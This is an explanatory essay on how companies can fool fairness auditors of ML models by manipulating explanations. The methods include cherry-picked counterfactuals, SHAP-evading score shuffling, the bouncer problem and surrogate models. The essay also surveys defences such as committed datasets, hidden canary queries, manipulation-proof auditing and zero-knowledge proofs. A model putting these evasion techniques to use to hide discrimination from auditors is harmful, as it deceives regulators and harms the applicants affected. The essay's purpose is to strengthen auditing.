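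A bank that didn't want to mention sex would have had seven explanations to choose from, all technically correct. None of them would show that the model ignores sex. The eighth, which does mention sex, wouldn't show that the model uses it, because any of the other changes might have been enough. One of the methods, DiCE, lets the user list which features an explanation may change, so a bank that leaves sex off the list will never get an explanation that mentions it.

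Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, define this practice precisely. The company first has to state which models and methods it uses and how it ranks the resulting explanations. An explanation is cherry-picked if it isn't the top-ranked one.

The company can choose how to rank the explanations after seeing them. In one of the paper's examples, a model rejects a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of 25,000. It would have accepted her if she were a man with an income of 28,000, or if she were 31 and had a permanent job and an income of 26,000. Ranking by the number of changed features favors the first explanation, which changes two features rather than three and reveals the role of gender. Ranking by distance from her real application favors the second, which is at a distance of 1.025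 rather than 1.044. Both rankings are standard, so a company that reports the second explanation can say that it ranks by distance.

Hinns and colleagues tested whether an auditor could detect cherry-picking from the usual measures of an explanation's quality, such as how many features it changes and how realistic the result is. These measures often varied more among legitimate explanations than between legitimate and cherry-picked ones, so cherry-picking was hard to detect even for an auditor with full access to the procedure.

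The choice can also extend to the model. *X Hacking* (2024) describes an analyst who tries many defensible combinations of model type, data preparation and treatment of missing values, then keeps one that predicts well and doesn't rank a certain feature among the most important by average SHAP value. If the company then uses this model to make decisions, the explanation at least describes the right model. Otherwise, the chosen model is a more elaborate surrogate for the one that decides.

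### Reordering the scores

Someone can also change the decisions after the model has produced its scores. Yuan and Dasgupta (2024), in *Fooling SHAP with Output Shuffling Attacks*, consider a broker who hosts somebody else's model and passes its scores on to customers. The model does not use sex, but the broker sorts each batch of scores and gives some of the women's scores to men. The attack requires no training data, no access to the model's internals and no recogniser of the kind scaffolded models use.

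The paper describes three versions. Dominance gives all the highest scores to the men. Swapping goes down the list once and exchanges the scores of any woman and man who are next to each other with the woman ahead. Mixing tosses a biased coin to decide whether the next score goes to a man. Here are the first two with four applicants:

| Applicant | Model's score | After dominance | After swapping |
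|---|---|---|---|
| Woman A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Man B | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Woman C | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Man D | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

SHAP can miss the attack because of the last row. It measures what sex contributes by comparing the average output over a set of rows before and after fixing the value of sex. Exchanging scores within the set doesn't change the average. Yuan and Dasgupta conclude that the difference is always zero, and so is the Shapley value of sex.

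The proof assumes that scores move only within the set of rows being averaged. Real SHAP software estimates these averages in various ways, and in the experiments its explanations often revealed the attack. When the researchers applied dominance to a German Credit model that used only the loan rate, gender became the most important feature in 67.1% of SHAP's explanations. When they reordered only the top 15% of the scores, gender came first in 1.7% of explanations and second or third in another 39.5%, which is a lot for a feature that the original model ignores.

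Swapping was harder to detect. On university admissions data, SHAP and LIME both gave research experience, the protected feature, almost no importance after a single round of swaps. LIME was better than SHAP at detecting stronger versions of the attack. Yuan and Dasgupta observe that the more accurately a method calculates Shapley values, the more vulnerable it is to swapping.

An auditor who calculated the gap between the groups would still see it. In the four-person example, the women's average falls from 0.80 to 0.65 after dominance, and the men's rises from 0.70 to 0.85.

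Sannaan Khan and Muhammad U. S. Khan tried to fool both kinds of check at once in *The Unseen Hand*. Their TIRA attacks make many small random swaps. One version goes down the sorted list several times and swaps neighbours with a set probability. The other swaps a person with somebody a few places lower. The researchers tested both on 520 patient records from Bangladesh and on German Credit, with gender as the protected feature. In the table, a positive gap means women receive more positive predictions than men.

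| Data and model | Gap before | Gap after, across all settings |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, logistic regression | 0.47 | −0.01 to 0.42 |
| Diabetes, neural network | 0.54 | 0.24 to 0.45 |
| German Credit, logistic regression | 0.09 | −0.03 to 0.08 |
| German Credit, neural network | −0.06 | −0.14 to −0.05 |

In the last row, the gap widened in five of the six settings, although the paper presents the attacks as pushing fairness metrics towards their ideal values. This is probably because the swaps always move women down and men up, which narrows the gap only if women start ahead.

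After the attack, SHAP gave gender a value of effectively zero. The paper shows this only for the diabetes data, where a positive prediction means a high risk of the disease. Women in that dataset have diabetes more often than men. The attack gives some women the lower risk scores of male patients, so a doctor who relied on the scores might miss their illness. The model would look fairer on the metrics and SHAP would show no use of gender, although gender alone determined whose scores changed.

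Reordering has a weakness that neither paper tests in an experiment. A person's score depends on who else is in the batch, so an auditor could submit one woman's data alone, submit it again with data from several men, and compare her two scores. With TIRA, even submitting the same file twice should give different results, unless the attacker fixes the random choices. Yuan and Dasgupta agree that consistency checks would help, but add that an attacker could remember earlier queries and answer accordingly. They also say the checks would work less well for systems that rank people against each other or keep learning, because their scores can change for legitimate reasons.

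## Why such explanations cannot certify a model

An auditor who approves a model because its PD plot is flat assumes that an unfair model would have produced a different plot. The attacks described so far deliberately break this assumption, but it can also fail when nobody is cheating, because an explanation reduces a model's behaviour to a few numbers that many combinations of model and dataset share.

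### A fair and an unfair model with the same plots

Suppose a lender has equal numbers of male and female applicants, and half of each group earn less than 40,000. Here are the scores from two models it might use:

| Applicant | Fair model | Unfair model |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, low income | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Man, low income | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Woman, high income | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Man, high income | 0.7 | 0.5 |

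The unfair model scores poor women 0.4 lower than poor men, but PD plots don't show this. Its PD plot for sex averages scores of 0.2 and 0.9 for women and 0.6 and 0.5 for men, which gives 0.55 for both, the same as for the fair model. The PD plot for income rises from 0.4 to 0.7 under either model. The models have no other features, so even a complete set of PD plots is the same for both. The demographic parity gap and the signed global Shapley value of sex are also zero for both models.

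Xin and colleagues warn that a PD plot can be flat either because a feature has no effect or because opposite effects cancel, as in the earlier example with two signs. In that example, the data are true and the unfair model contains no recogniser or other trick.

The lender could choose from many such models. Starting from the fair one, it can add any amount up to 0.3 to the scores of poor men and rich women and subtract the same amount from everyone else's without changing the plots. This works because the model has four scores, while the two plots fix only three independent quantities. A realistic model has far more scores, but its plot for sex still has two points.

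Some summaries differ between the two models because opposite effects don't cancel out in them. If the background set contains all the applicants, the average absolute SHAP value for sex is 0.1 for the unfair model and 0 for the fair one. ICE curves would also show the difference.

### Agreement on real cases

The reverse also happens: two models can treat every real person alike and have different plots. Baniecki and colleagues give limits on how far an explanation can differ between two models f and f′ on the same data. For PD plots and conditional dependence (CD), the limits are

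|PD(z; f) − PD(z; f′)| ≤ the largest |f(x) − f′(x)| over all inputs x,

|CD(z; f) − CD(z; f′)| ≤ the largest |f(x) − f′(x)| over realistic inputs x.

Both models' plots average predictions over the same rows, so the averages can't differ by more than the models' largest difference on any single row. A partial dependence (PD) plot includes rows that describe impossible people, so the limit on the difference between two PD plots has to account for those rows too.

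An auditor who compares two models on real customers doesn't learn how they score the impossible rows. If 60 of 100 rows are impossible once age is set to 20, two models with identical scores for every real driver can have PD plots that are 0.6 apart at that age. Xin and colleagues' attack relies on this. Where changing a feature never produces an impossible row, as with sex in the table above, two models that agree on all realistic inputs must have identical PD plots for that feature.

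Conditional dependence removes the freedom, but at a cost. Suppose every driver got a licence at exactly 18. Model A predicts a risk of 0.01 × age, and model B predicts 0.01 × (years with a licence + 18). They agree on every real driver. Between ages 20 and 70, their plots for age look like this:

| Plot for age | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | Rises by 0.5 | Flat |
| Conditional dependence | Rises by 0.5 | Rises by 0.5 |
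| Accumulated local effects | Rises by 0.5 | Flat |

A conditional dependence plot depends only on the model's predictions for realistic cases, so a company can't change the plot without changing those predictions. For the same reason, the plot can't show whether a model uses age or a feature correlated with age. Conditional dependence was also less robust than partial dependence when researchers altered the data.

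For ALE plots, the limit is the distance along the axis times the largest difference between the two models' slopes at realistic inputs. The slopes with respect to age are 0.01 for model A and 0 for model B, so the limit over 50 years is 0.5, which these two models reach. Two models can make the same predictions for everyone but have very different ALE plots, so this method, like the other two, has a weakness for the auditor.

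Chance often determines whether training produces a model like A or one like B. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of correlated features can be at once faithful (match the model), stable (stay the same after retraining) and complete (put every pair of features in order). The proof assumes that some training runs produce a model that relies more on the first of two correlated features, while others produce a model that relies more on the second. A stable ranking gives the same order for both models, so it is wrong about one of them. It can avoid this only by declaring a tie, which makes it incomplete.

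In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings. Averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models reduced reversals to below 1%, but the average describes a collection of models rather than the one the company uses.

Caraker and colleagues conclude that SHAP is unreliable for finding discrimination through proxies, which are features that stand in for a sensitive one. The theorem is less of a problem than this suggests for an auditor with a single finished model, because a feature ranking can still be faithful to that model.

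### Repeating the calculation and testing the sample

An auditor who distrusts the company's plot can recompute it, which would expose a false curve or odd settings. But if the company altered the file, a correct calculation gives the same misleading plot, whichever software the auditor uses. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) makes a similar point about auditors who pool their results. A cryptographic proof can show that they calculated a fairness metric correctly, but not that the numbers they entered were the model's real answers.

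Independent data would solve this problem, but not the problem of scaffolded models or surrogates.

Statistical tests of the company's sample have a related limit, because their results depend only on the material the auditor holds. If an honest company and a dishonest one would send the same material, a test flags them equally often, so its chance of catching the dishonest one is no better than its false alarm rate.

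More material helps, but even the full dataset that the supervisory authority uses in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* comes from the company. If the company altered that dataset and then drew a random sample from it, the tests would not detect the alteration.

### What an attribution leaves open

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a more general result about explanations of single predictions. It covers every method with two properties:

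- The attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction over the baseline. The paper calls this completeness, a different sense of the word from the one above.
- If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. The paper calls this linearity.

SHAP has both. (Caraker and colleagues describe the theorem as proving that the two properties can't coexist, which is a mistake.)

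Suppose a model uses only income to score applicants. An applicant who earns 30,000 has a score of 0.5 and wants to know whether earning 5,000 more would help. The baseline is a man who earns 80,000 and also has a score of 0.5, so SHAP gives income a value of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The score at 35,000 could be 0.6, 0.4 or 0.5. The SHAP value is zero in all three cases, so the applicant can't tell from it whether earning 5,000 more would help.

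The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature can take any value in an interval around the case, and some of the baseline lies in that interval but outside the range that the question is about. Second, for any behaviour inside that range, the set of possible models includes every model that behaves this way there and consists of two linear pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption.

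Under these assumptions, for any behaviour near the case and any attribution, there is a model that has both. Two models can therefore have the same attribution but behave differently near the case. Suppose an auditor uses a test based only on the attribution to decide which of the two a model is. Because the attribution is the same, the test identifies the model as the second with the same probability h in either case. It is therefore right about the first model with probability 1 − h and about the second with probability h. These probabilities always add up to 1, as they would if the auditor ignored the attribution and guessed.

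This is a worst case over all possible models, and the models people train might be easier to explain. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They used each explanation method to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all, within 10% of the feature's range. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and simple gradients did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but in many cases were no better than guessing.

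The theorem concerns single predictions, not PD plots. It requires a feature that is continuous or has more than a few values, so it doesn't apply to one with only two, such as sex in the lender's file. Querying a model directly can still reveal how it behaves. By the paper's calculation for one example with ten features, about 20,000 queries would detect a sensitive model more than 90% of the time and never flag an insensitive one.

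### The bouncer problem

People affected by a decision usually can't send the model thousands of queries. They get one decision and one explanation. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare them to someone turned away by a nightclub bouncer who blames their shoes when the real reason is their skin colour.

The paper assumes a model that answers yes or no and runs on the company's computers. The model's features are either legitimate or discriminatory, and the model is legitimate if changing the discriminatory features never changes its decision. The applicant can check that the explanation fits her case and agrees with her decision, but not whether the same reasons led to the same decision for other people.

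The company can then deceive her as follows:

1. Make the decision with the discriminatory model.
2. Find a legitimate model that makes the same decision for this applicant.
3. Explain the legitimate model's decision and send her that explanation.

The company can easily find a legitimate model that matches its real model's decision, because for any applicant and any decision, exactly half of all possible legitimate models would give that decision. If the real model is a decision tree, the company can delete the questions about sensitive features and keep the branches that the applicant followed. The applicant therefore cannot detect the lie from a single explanation.

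Two decisions together can reveal that a model discriminates. If two people have the same legitimate features but get different decisions, the model must have used a discriminatory feature. Le Merrer and Trédan call this an incoherent pair and prove that every discriminatory model has at least one. Finding one may require searching all possible inputs, though, and failing to find one doesn't prove that the model is fair.

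They tested how long the search might take with 30 neural networks trained on the German Credit data. Replacing a person's employment, age, foreigner status, and sex and marital status with somebody else's changed the decision 4.25% of the time. Replacing only sex and marital status changed it 0.27% of the time. At these rates, an auditor would need about 106 and 1,700 random pairs, respectively, to have a 99% chance of finding an incoherent one. The paper gives 160 and 2,555, but those figures correspond to a 99.9% chance.

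The paper concludes from these numbers that detection is hard, but incoherent pairs are rare in these networks because the sensitive features rarely change a decision. Stronger discrimination is easier to find. The lender in the previous section rejected ten of its 50 female applicants because of their sex. Changing "woman" to "man" would reverse a fifth of the decisions about women, so about 20 randomly chosen applications would be enough to detect the discrimination. The company could still make detection harder by limiting how many queries an outsider may send.

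### Explanations between opposed parties

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that the value of an explanation depends on whether the people giving and receiving it want the same thing. A company that builds a skin cancer detector and the doctors who use it both want it to work, so the company will look for the most informative explanation. A bank that has refused a customer a loan would prefer an explanation that the customer can't use against it.

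The bank can choose a convenient explanation without lying, because a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision. The explanation depends on the method, settings, model and reference dataset, all of which the bank can pick, and Bordt and colleagues show how much these choices matter. For one person in the Adult data, SHAP gave a large weight to age, while a method based on counterfactuals gave the most weight to capital gains. On a diabetes dataset, a linear model and a random forest made the same prediction in 94% of cases, but their SHAP explanations could differ even for a patient who got the same prediction from both. On breast cancer data, the SHAP explanation of a model with 96% accuracy was hard to distinguish from that of a model trained on random labels.

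They also argue that explanations become redundant once an examiner can check them. To check an explanation against the model's decisions, the examiner has to query the model, and could use the same access to test for discrimination directly. Inspecting the source code would rule out some forms of cheating, but it wouldn't show which of several reasonable explanations was right.

Bordt and colleagues' argument is about explanations of single decisions, and applying it to global explanations takes some care. A PD plot for sex is built from direct tests, since each row shows what the model does when only sex changes. Bordt and colleagues accept that an examiner's tests may resemble an explanation method, but say that what matters is who designs and runs them. A PD plot is close to the test they recommend if an auditor computes it on independently collected rows and keeps each row's result,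 but not if the company supplies only the finished plot.

### Developers, combined methods and traces

Explanations are still useful. Bordt and colleagues themselves recommend them for debugging and scientific discovery, and a developer looking for mistakes has no reason to poison the data. The theorems above hold even when no one is dishonest, so a developer can be misled too. But a developer who sees a strange plot can check individual cases or retrain the model, and loses little if the plot was misleading. An auditor who approves a model because nothing looks strange has nothing to prompt those checks.

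Using several explanation methods makes an attack harder. Baniecki and Biecek describe an experiment in which researchers altered an image to change the explanation from one method. The average of several methods' explanations changed less, because the attack had targeted only one of them. But a company that expects several methods can target them together, as Mia and Pritom did with a single recogniser for LIME and SHAP.

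Combining methods also helps little if they share a weakness. In the table of four applicants, the PD plots, the demographic parity gap and the signed Shapley value all fail to show the discrimination, because opposite effects cancel out in each of them. When methods give conflicting results, the auditor can't treat this as a sign of cheating, since the same happens with models that nobody has manipulated.

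Large changes to the data tend to leave traces. In *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, the tests easily caught most attacks that changed people's characteristics. But an auditor can recognise such traces only by comparing the data with a reliable reference, and a scaffolded model leaves no traces in the data.

More queries also help only partly. *Fairness Auditing* (2026) studies companies that show the auditor a compliant model and then use a different one. A larger audit and a stricter fairness requirement reduced the scope for this switch but did not eliminate it. The paper also cites an earlier proof that, when the possible models are varied enough, no method of choosing queries does better than picking them at random.

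### Damning and reassuring explanations

If a company supplies the data and the plot still looks bad, the auditor has some reason to believe it, since the company is unlikely to have manufactured evidence against itself. Suppose 50 of 100 lenders use unfair models, and 40 of those 50 manage to flatten their plots. Of the 50 fair lenders, 45 have flat plots, and five have plots that look bad because of chance or correlated features. The auditor sees 85 flat plots, of which 40, or 47%, come from unfair lenders, barely less than the 50% of all lenders that are unfair. Of the 15 bad plots, ten, or 67%, come from unfair lenders.

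The advantage disappears if an opponent supplies the data. In the heart-attack audit described earlier, the attack that made a model look even-handed could also make it look suspicious. Suppose a rival can make 40 of the 50 fair lenders look bad, while 45 of the unfair ones look bad without manipulation. Only 53% of the damning plots then come from unfair lenders. A damning explanation is therefore better evidence than a reassuring one only when it goes against the interests of whoever supplied the data.

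Even then, it is much weaker evidence than an incoherent pair. If an auditor submits a real woman's application twice, changing only her sex, and gets different decisions, the model has used sex in her case. Poisoning a dataset cannot produce this result, because both decisions come directly from the model. The unfair model in the table of four applicants would fail this test because changing an applicant's sex always changes the score by 0.4, even though the model's PD plot for sex is flat and its gap is zero.

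## What an auditor has to control instead

In a paired test, the auditor writes both applications, so the company can't choose convenient ones. An auditor can also control other parts of the audit, such as the data, the queries and the model version the company uses afterwards. Each control stops some manipulations but leaves others possible.

### Data the auditor collects

An auditor worried that a company may doctor its data can use data from another source. PD plots and SHAP need only people's features, not their outcomes, so a survey or another institution's records might be enough. Because the company never handles this data, it can't poison the dataset or supply a misleading background set. If the auditor also decides how to group ages and races, the company can't make a feature look unimportant by regrouping it.

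The sample doesn't have to be large. In the earlier example where half of the lender's applicants had low incomes, the PD plot showed a gap of 0.20 between men and women. With 400 independently collected rows, the standard error of that gap would be only 0.01.

Getting the right columns is often harder. A lender's model may use repayment records from its own earlier loans, which no survey can supply. The company can also object that the auditor's sample doesn't resemble its customers.

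Genuine data don't help against a model that detects the audit, such as the one Xin and colleagues built to flatten PD plots. The auditor would also have to examine the model's outputs for individual inputs, for example with individual conditional expectation curves or the anomaly detection Carmichael and Scheirer designed for scaffolded models.

### A dataset the company commits to in advance

If only the company has the necessary columns, the auditor can require the company to commit to a dataset before learning which rows it will have to hand over. To do this, the company publishes a cryptographic commitment, a short string that reveals nothing about the data but matches only that dataset, so the company can't substitute another one later.

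One common way to build such a string uses a hash function, which turns any file into a short code. Changing a single digit of the file changes the code, and nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same one. The audit then works as follows:

1. The company adds a secret random number to each applicant's record and hashes it. It hashes the resulting codes together in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and so on until one code is left. It gives this code to the auditor, along with the number of records.
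2. The auditor draws row numbers at random.
3. The company hands over those records, their secret numbers and the neighbouring codes needed to recalculate the final one. With 100,000 records, that is 17 codes for each row.
4. The auditor recalculates the final code and rejects any row that doesn't lead to it.

This stops a company from sending true records but picking only those that suit it. In the earlier example with four kinds of men, the company's selection shrank the SHAP value of sex from −0.20 to −0.05. If the auditor drew 200 rows at random, the value would land between about −0.22 and −0.18 in 95% of audits. The company still avoids revealing the whole file, which was its original reason for sending only a sample.

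A commitment can't show that the records were true when the company committed to them. A lender could raise every low income and then commit to the altered file. The auditor therefore has to compare some of the drawn rows with outside evidence, such as payslips or the applicants' own copies. If 300 randomly drawn rows all turn out to be true, the auditor can be 95% confident that less than about 1% of the file is false. The auditor needs this figure to apply the earlier limit on how far false rows can move a PD plot.

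Checking rows this way can catch false records but not missing ones. If the lender deleted the records of low earners before committing, every remaining row would still pass. To find missing records, the auditor has to get a sample of known applicants from a source outside the file and check whether they are in it.

### Queries that look like ordinary cases

Companies do watch what investigators ask. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public library of advertisements, which Japanese regulators were using to look for scams. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names the regulators searched for, ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements that came up, which made the problem look smaller than it was.

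An auditor can avoid being recognised by applying through the same channel as everyone else, with realistic applications spread over time. A scaffolded model cannot distinguish these from ordinary applications, so it applies its real rule. This works well for a feature like sex, which can usually be changed on its own and still give an ordinary applicant. For age, the auditor would also have to change driving experience to keep the applicant realistic, and could not tell which of the two had changed the price. A lender that checks identities and credit files would also reject invented applicants, so the auditor may need volunteers or a regulator's help.

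#### Hiding the audit in a larger set

If the company knows it is being audited, it can falsify its answers, and it may not need to falsify many. Godinot and colleagues calculate that hiding 0.01 of a demographic parity gap takes only two false answers out of 400 if the groups are equally large.

The protocol keeps the company from learning which answers the auditor checks. The company and the auditor agree on a large candidate set, and the company records its model's decision on every row and commits to the results. The auditor then looks up a random subset using private information retrieval. The auditor sends each row number encrypted, the company's computer combines it with the whole table of answers, and only the auditor can decrypt the result. In the reported timings, a lookup in a one-gibibyte table took about 0.12 seconds.

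To catch false answers, the auditor includes some "canaries", which are rows whose true decisions the auditor already knows, for instance from having submitted them as an ordinary customer. If the company falsifies m of n answers, and each of k canaries has a probability q of going unrecognised, then

P(detection) = 1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k.

Godinot and colleagues simulated a company that wants to hide half of its gap. The candidate set was twice as large as the audit set. The figures below are for 50 canaries.

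| Dataset and attribute | True gap | False answers, audit set known | False answers, audit set hidden | Detection, known | Detection, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 0.164 | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| COMPAS, gender | 0.148 | 20 | 79 | 44% | 68% |
| Credit card default, gender | 0.028 | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech, language | 0.008 | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The improvement is probably smaller than in the table. The figures for the hidden audit assume that the company removes its whole gap from the candidate set, to be safe against an unlucky draw. On COMPAS with race, a rough calculation suggests that the company would need about 95 false answers for an 80% chance of passing, and the auditor would then detect the fraud about 75% of the time instead of 90%. A company willing to accept a 50% chance of passing could falsify the same share of answers as before.

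The last row of the table also shows that canaries help little when the gap is small and one group makes up only 8% of the data. Godinot and colleagues recommend large candidate sets and balanced samples. They acknowledge that the company can still see the whole candidate set, so a set full of 20-year-olds with thirty years of driving experience would still make a scaffolded model switch to its harmless-looking predictions.

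### Models that change after the audit

A company can also answer every query honestly and then replace the model. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, call an audit manipulation-proof if it prevents this from mattering. The auditor knows what type of model the company uses and ends up with an estimate μ̂ of the gap. The audit is manipulation-proof to within ε if every model h of that type that gives the same answers to the auditor's queries satisfies

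|gap(h) − μ̂| ≤ ε.

Random sampling can give a good estimate without meeting this condition. In Yan and Zhang's example, the auditor queries a random half of one group and estimates the gap accurately. The company can then change its decisions for the other half, which can move the true gap by up to 0.5.

An auditor who knows the type of model can need far fewer queries. Suppose the auditor knows that the lender accepts everyone above some income, perhaps with different cut-offs for men and women. If there are 1,000 possible incomes, the auditor can find each cut-off in ten queries by repeatedly halving the range, so twenty queries determine every decision the model can make. For linear models with d features, and under suitable assumptions about the data, the number of queries grows as d × log(1/ε), while random sampling needs about 1/ε² just to estimate the gap. With ten features and ε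 = 0.01, that is about 46 queries compared with 10,000, ignoring constant factors.

Yan and Zhang's best algorithm takes too long to run in practice, so they also give a randomised version that needs somewhat more queries. They analyse demographic parity, but note that the method could be adapted to other properties of a model. The gap between two points on a PD plot is one such property. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) extends the approach to related fairness measures. It describes manipulation-proof auditing of less common measures, such as a model's level of privacy, as an open problem. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) proposes an audit meant to reveal less of the company's model. Each query combines one person from each protected group, and the company identifies the pair it treats most differently.

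If the company can use any model at all, twenty answers fix only twenty decisions. *Fairness Auditing* calculates how far the gap can then grow. For a budget of B queries, the increase is at least

(N − B) / (size of the larger group),

where N is the number of people whose decisions the company could reverse to widen the gap. The lender with the ten disputed decisions accepted 30 of 50 men and 18 of 50 women. It could widen its gap by accepting the other 20 men and rejecting the 18 women, so N is 38. Even if the auditor picks the best 20 people to query, the company can add 18/50 = 0.36 and raise the gap from 0.24 to 0.60. If the auditor picks them at random, only about eight will be among the 38, and the gap could reach about 0.85. This is the worst case, and in the paper's experiments with ordinary models the gap grew less than the formula allows.

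### Statistics from real decisions

The auditor can examine the decisions a model has already made instead of trying to predict future ones. The company commits to a log of its decisions, and the auditor checks a random sample against the letters sent to applicants. The statistics then describe the rule that was in force, even if the company showed the auditor a surrogate, a scaffolded model or an earlier version. With 500 men and 500 women, a gap of 0.24 between their approval rates has a standard error of about 0.03.

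The gap alone doesn't show whether the company had a legitimate reason for it, so the auditor has to compare similar people. In the lender's case, splitting the decisions by income would show that, among applicants who earned between 30,000 and 40,000, the lender accepted every man and rejected every woman. The split also exposes discrimination that cancels out overall, as in the example where poor women and rich men had lower scores. With many features, though, few applicants will closely match anyone of the other sex. The auditor can compute these statistics only after the model has made decisions about real people.

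### Code, weights and readable models

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes several levels of access beyond the black box. Grey-box access adds some internal information, white-box access includes all the model's weights, and outside-the-box access covers the training code, data, documentation and results of internal tests. The paper concludes that white-box and outside-the-box access allow much more scrutiny than black-box access, partly because a developer who knows the black-box tests can adjust the model's outputs on those tests without fixing the underlying flaw.

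*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and describes the results as guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. For a scaffolded model, this guarantee holds for each individual answer but not for the explanation that LIME or SHAP builds from unrealistic inputs. If a company gives the auditor special answers, the guarantee doesn't hold for individual answers either.

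An auditor who reads the code would find any step that reorders scores, as well as the recognisers and special training terms described earlier. The auditor should also rebuild the model from the code and training data and compare its outputs with the company's real decisions, since the company may be running a different model. The auditor would need records of the company's other attempts to tell whether it had trained many ordinary models and kept the most convenient one.

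Companies worry that auditors will leak their models. Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of protection:

- Auditors can run tests through an interface that doesn't let them copy the weights. In one version, they develop their tests on a mock model and mock data, and the tests then run on the real ones.
- They can work at the company's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency already does this with more than 300 inspectors at nuclear facilities.
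- Contracts and laws can punish leaks and conflicts of interest, as they do in financial auditing.

An auditor doesn't need explanation data if the model is simple enough to read. If the lender's model is the list "accept men who earn at least 30,000 and women who earn at least 40,000", the auditor can see the discrimination by reading it. The surrogates from LaundryML are just as readable, so the auditor has to check that the list shown is the one that makes the decisions. A single mismatch with a past decision proves that it isn't. If the lender had shown the fairwashed list, which disagrees with 10% of its decisions, 30 randomly chosen past decisions would include a mismatch about 96% of the time. Readable models can still discriminate through proxies, and a company may say that a short list predicts less accurately than its black box.

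### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that it carried out an agreed calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers it used. For an explanation, a simplified version works like this:

1. The company commits to its model's weights.
2. The company and the auditor agree on the explanation method and its settings. Software turns the calculation into a long list of equations, each of which covers one small step, such as a multiplication.
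3. The company runs the calculation and commits to the result of every step. The results satisfy all the equations only if it made no mistakes and used the committed weights.
4. The software combines the equations using random numbers that the company couldn't have chosen. An error in any step would almost certainly spoil the combined result, so a short proof can cover the whole calculation.
5. The auditor runs a program that checks the proof against the commitment and the explanation. The auditor never sees the weights.

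*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for proving where LIME explanations come from. A loan applicant, for example, receives the decision, the explanation and a proof that both come from the model the company committed to. This prevents the company from explaining a surrogate or quietly using a different model for some customers.

The system also prevents the company from rerunning LIME until sex drops out of the explanation. The company commits to a random number before the customer sends another, and the sum of the two determines the altered copies that LIME uses, so neither side can choose them alone. The system proves only that LIME's simple model is close to the best possible fit, which takes much less time than proving every step of the fitting.

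Yadav and colleagues tested the system on three datasets, with 300 altered copies per explanation. They also tried BorderLIME, which first looks for a nearby point where the decision changes and explains the model there. These are the average costs for neural networks:

| | LIME | BorderLIME |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce a proof | 1.17 minutes | 4.85 minutes |
| Time to check it | 0.11 seconds | 0.30 seconds |
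| Size of the proof | 10.4 KB | 18.3 KB |

The networks were small, with two layers of 16 neurons, and the computer had 64 processors. Rounding the weights so that the proof software could handle them lowered accuracy by about 1%. The system doesn't cover PD plots. A PD plot for sex on 1,000 rows needs 2,000 queries, so if proof time grew in proportion to the number of queries, a proof for a network of this size would take about eight minutes.

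For a PD plot or SHAP values, the lender would have to commit to the explanation data as well. The proof would show that the plot follows from those rows, but not that the rows describe real people. If the lender raised all the low incomes before committing, it could produce a valid proof of a flat plot. The auditor would still have to collect the data or check them against outside records.

A proof also doesn't rule out a deceptive model. If the committed model is scaffolded, the proof only confirms that LIME produced the harmless explanation. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge this for models trained to give innocuous explanations, and say that preventing it would require a proof of the training process. Such proofs exist, but an auditor would still have to judge whether the training procedure and data were acceptable.

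Companies can also prove properties of a model's decisions instead of its explanations. Godinot and colleagues mention a 2025 protocol by Franzese and colleagues that verifies fairness on the data a model receives in use. They caution that such cryptographic proofs need the company's cooperation and can require a lot of computing. Secure hardware is an alternative, but it requires trust in the manufacturer.

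### What the rules require

In the United States, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) publishes guidance for the state regulators who review insurers' pricing models. According to Xin and colleagues, the NAIC extended this guidance in 2022 to tree-based models such as random forests. Insurers that use these models should provide interpretability plots of how each predictor relates to the outcome, with rational explanations for what the plots show. The guidance also recommends variable importance plots. Xin and colleagues describe the insurer as producing the plots and mention no rule about who supplies the data.

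Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, such as those used for credit scoring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that uses the system owes them "clear and meaningful explanations" of its role and of the main elements of the decision. The paragraph that creates this right doesn't specify an explanation method or who supplies the explanation data. It also concerns single decisions, so rejected applicants still face the bouncer problem, in which a person can't tell from one explanation whether it is truthful.

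The status of this right in December 2026 is slightly unclear. The act's general start date was 2 August 2026, but an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), delayed some of the rules. Under the amended *Article 113*, most of the rules on classifying high-risk systems, and the duties attached to them, start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. These rules are in Chapter III, while Article 86 is in Chapter IX, according to the guide *EU AI Act Article 86*. The law firm Steptoe says in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* that obligations the amendment doesn't address keep their original dates.

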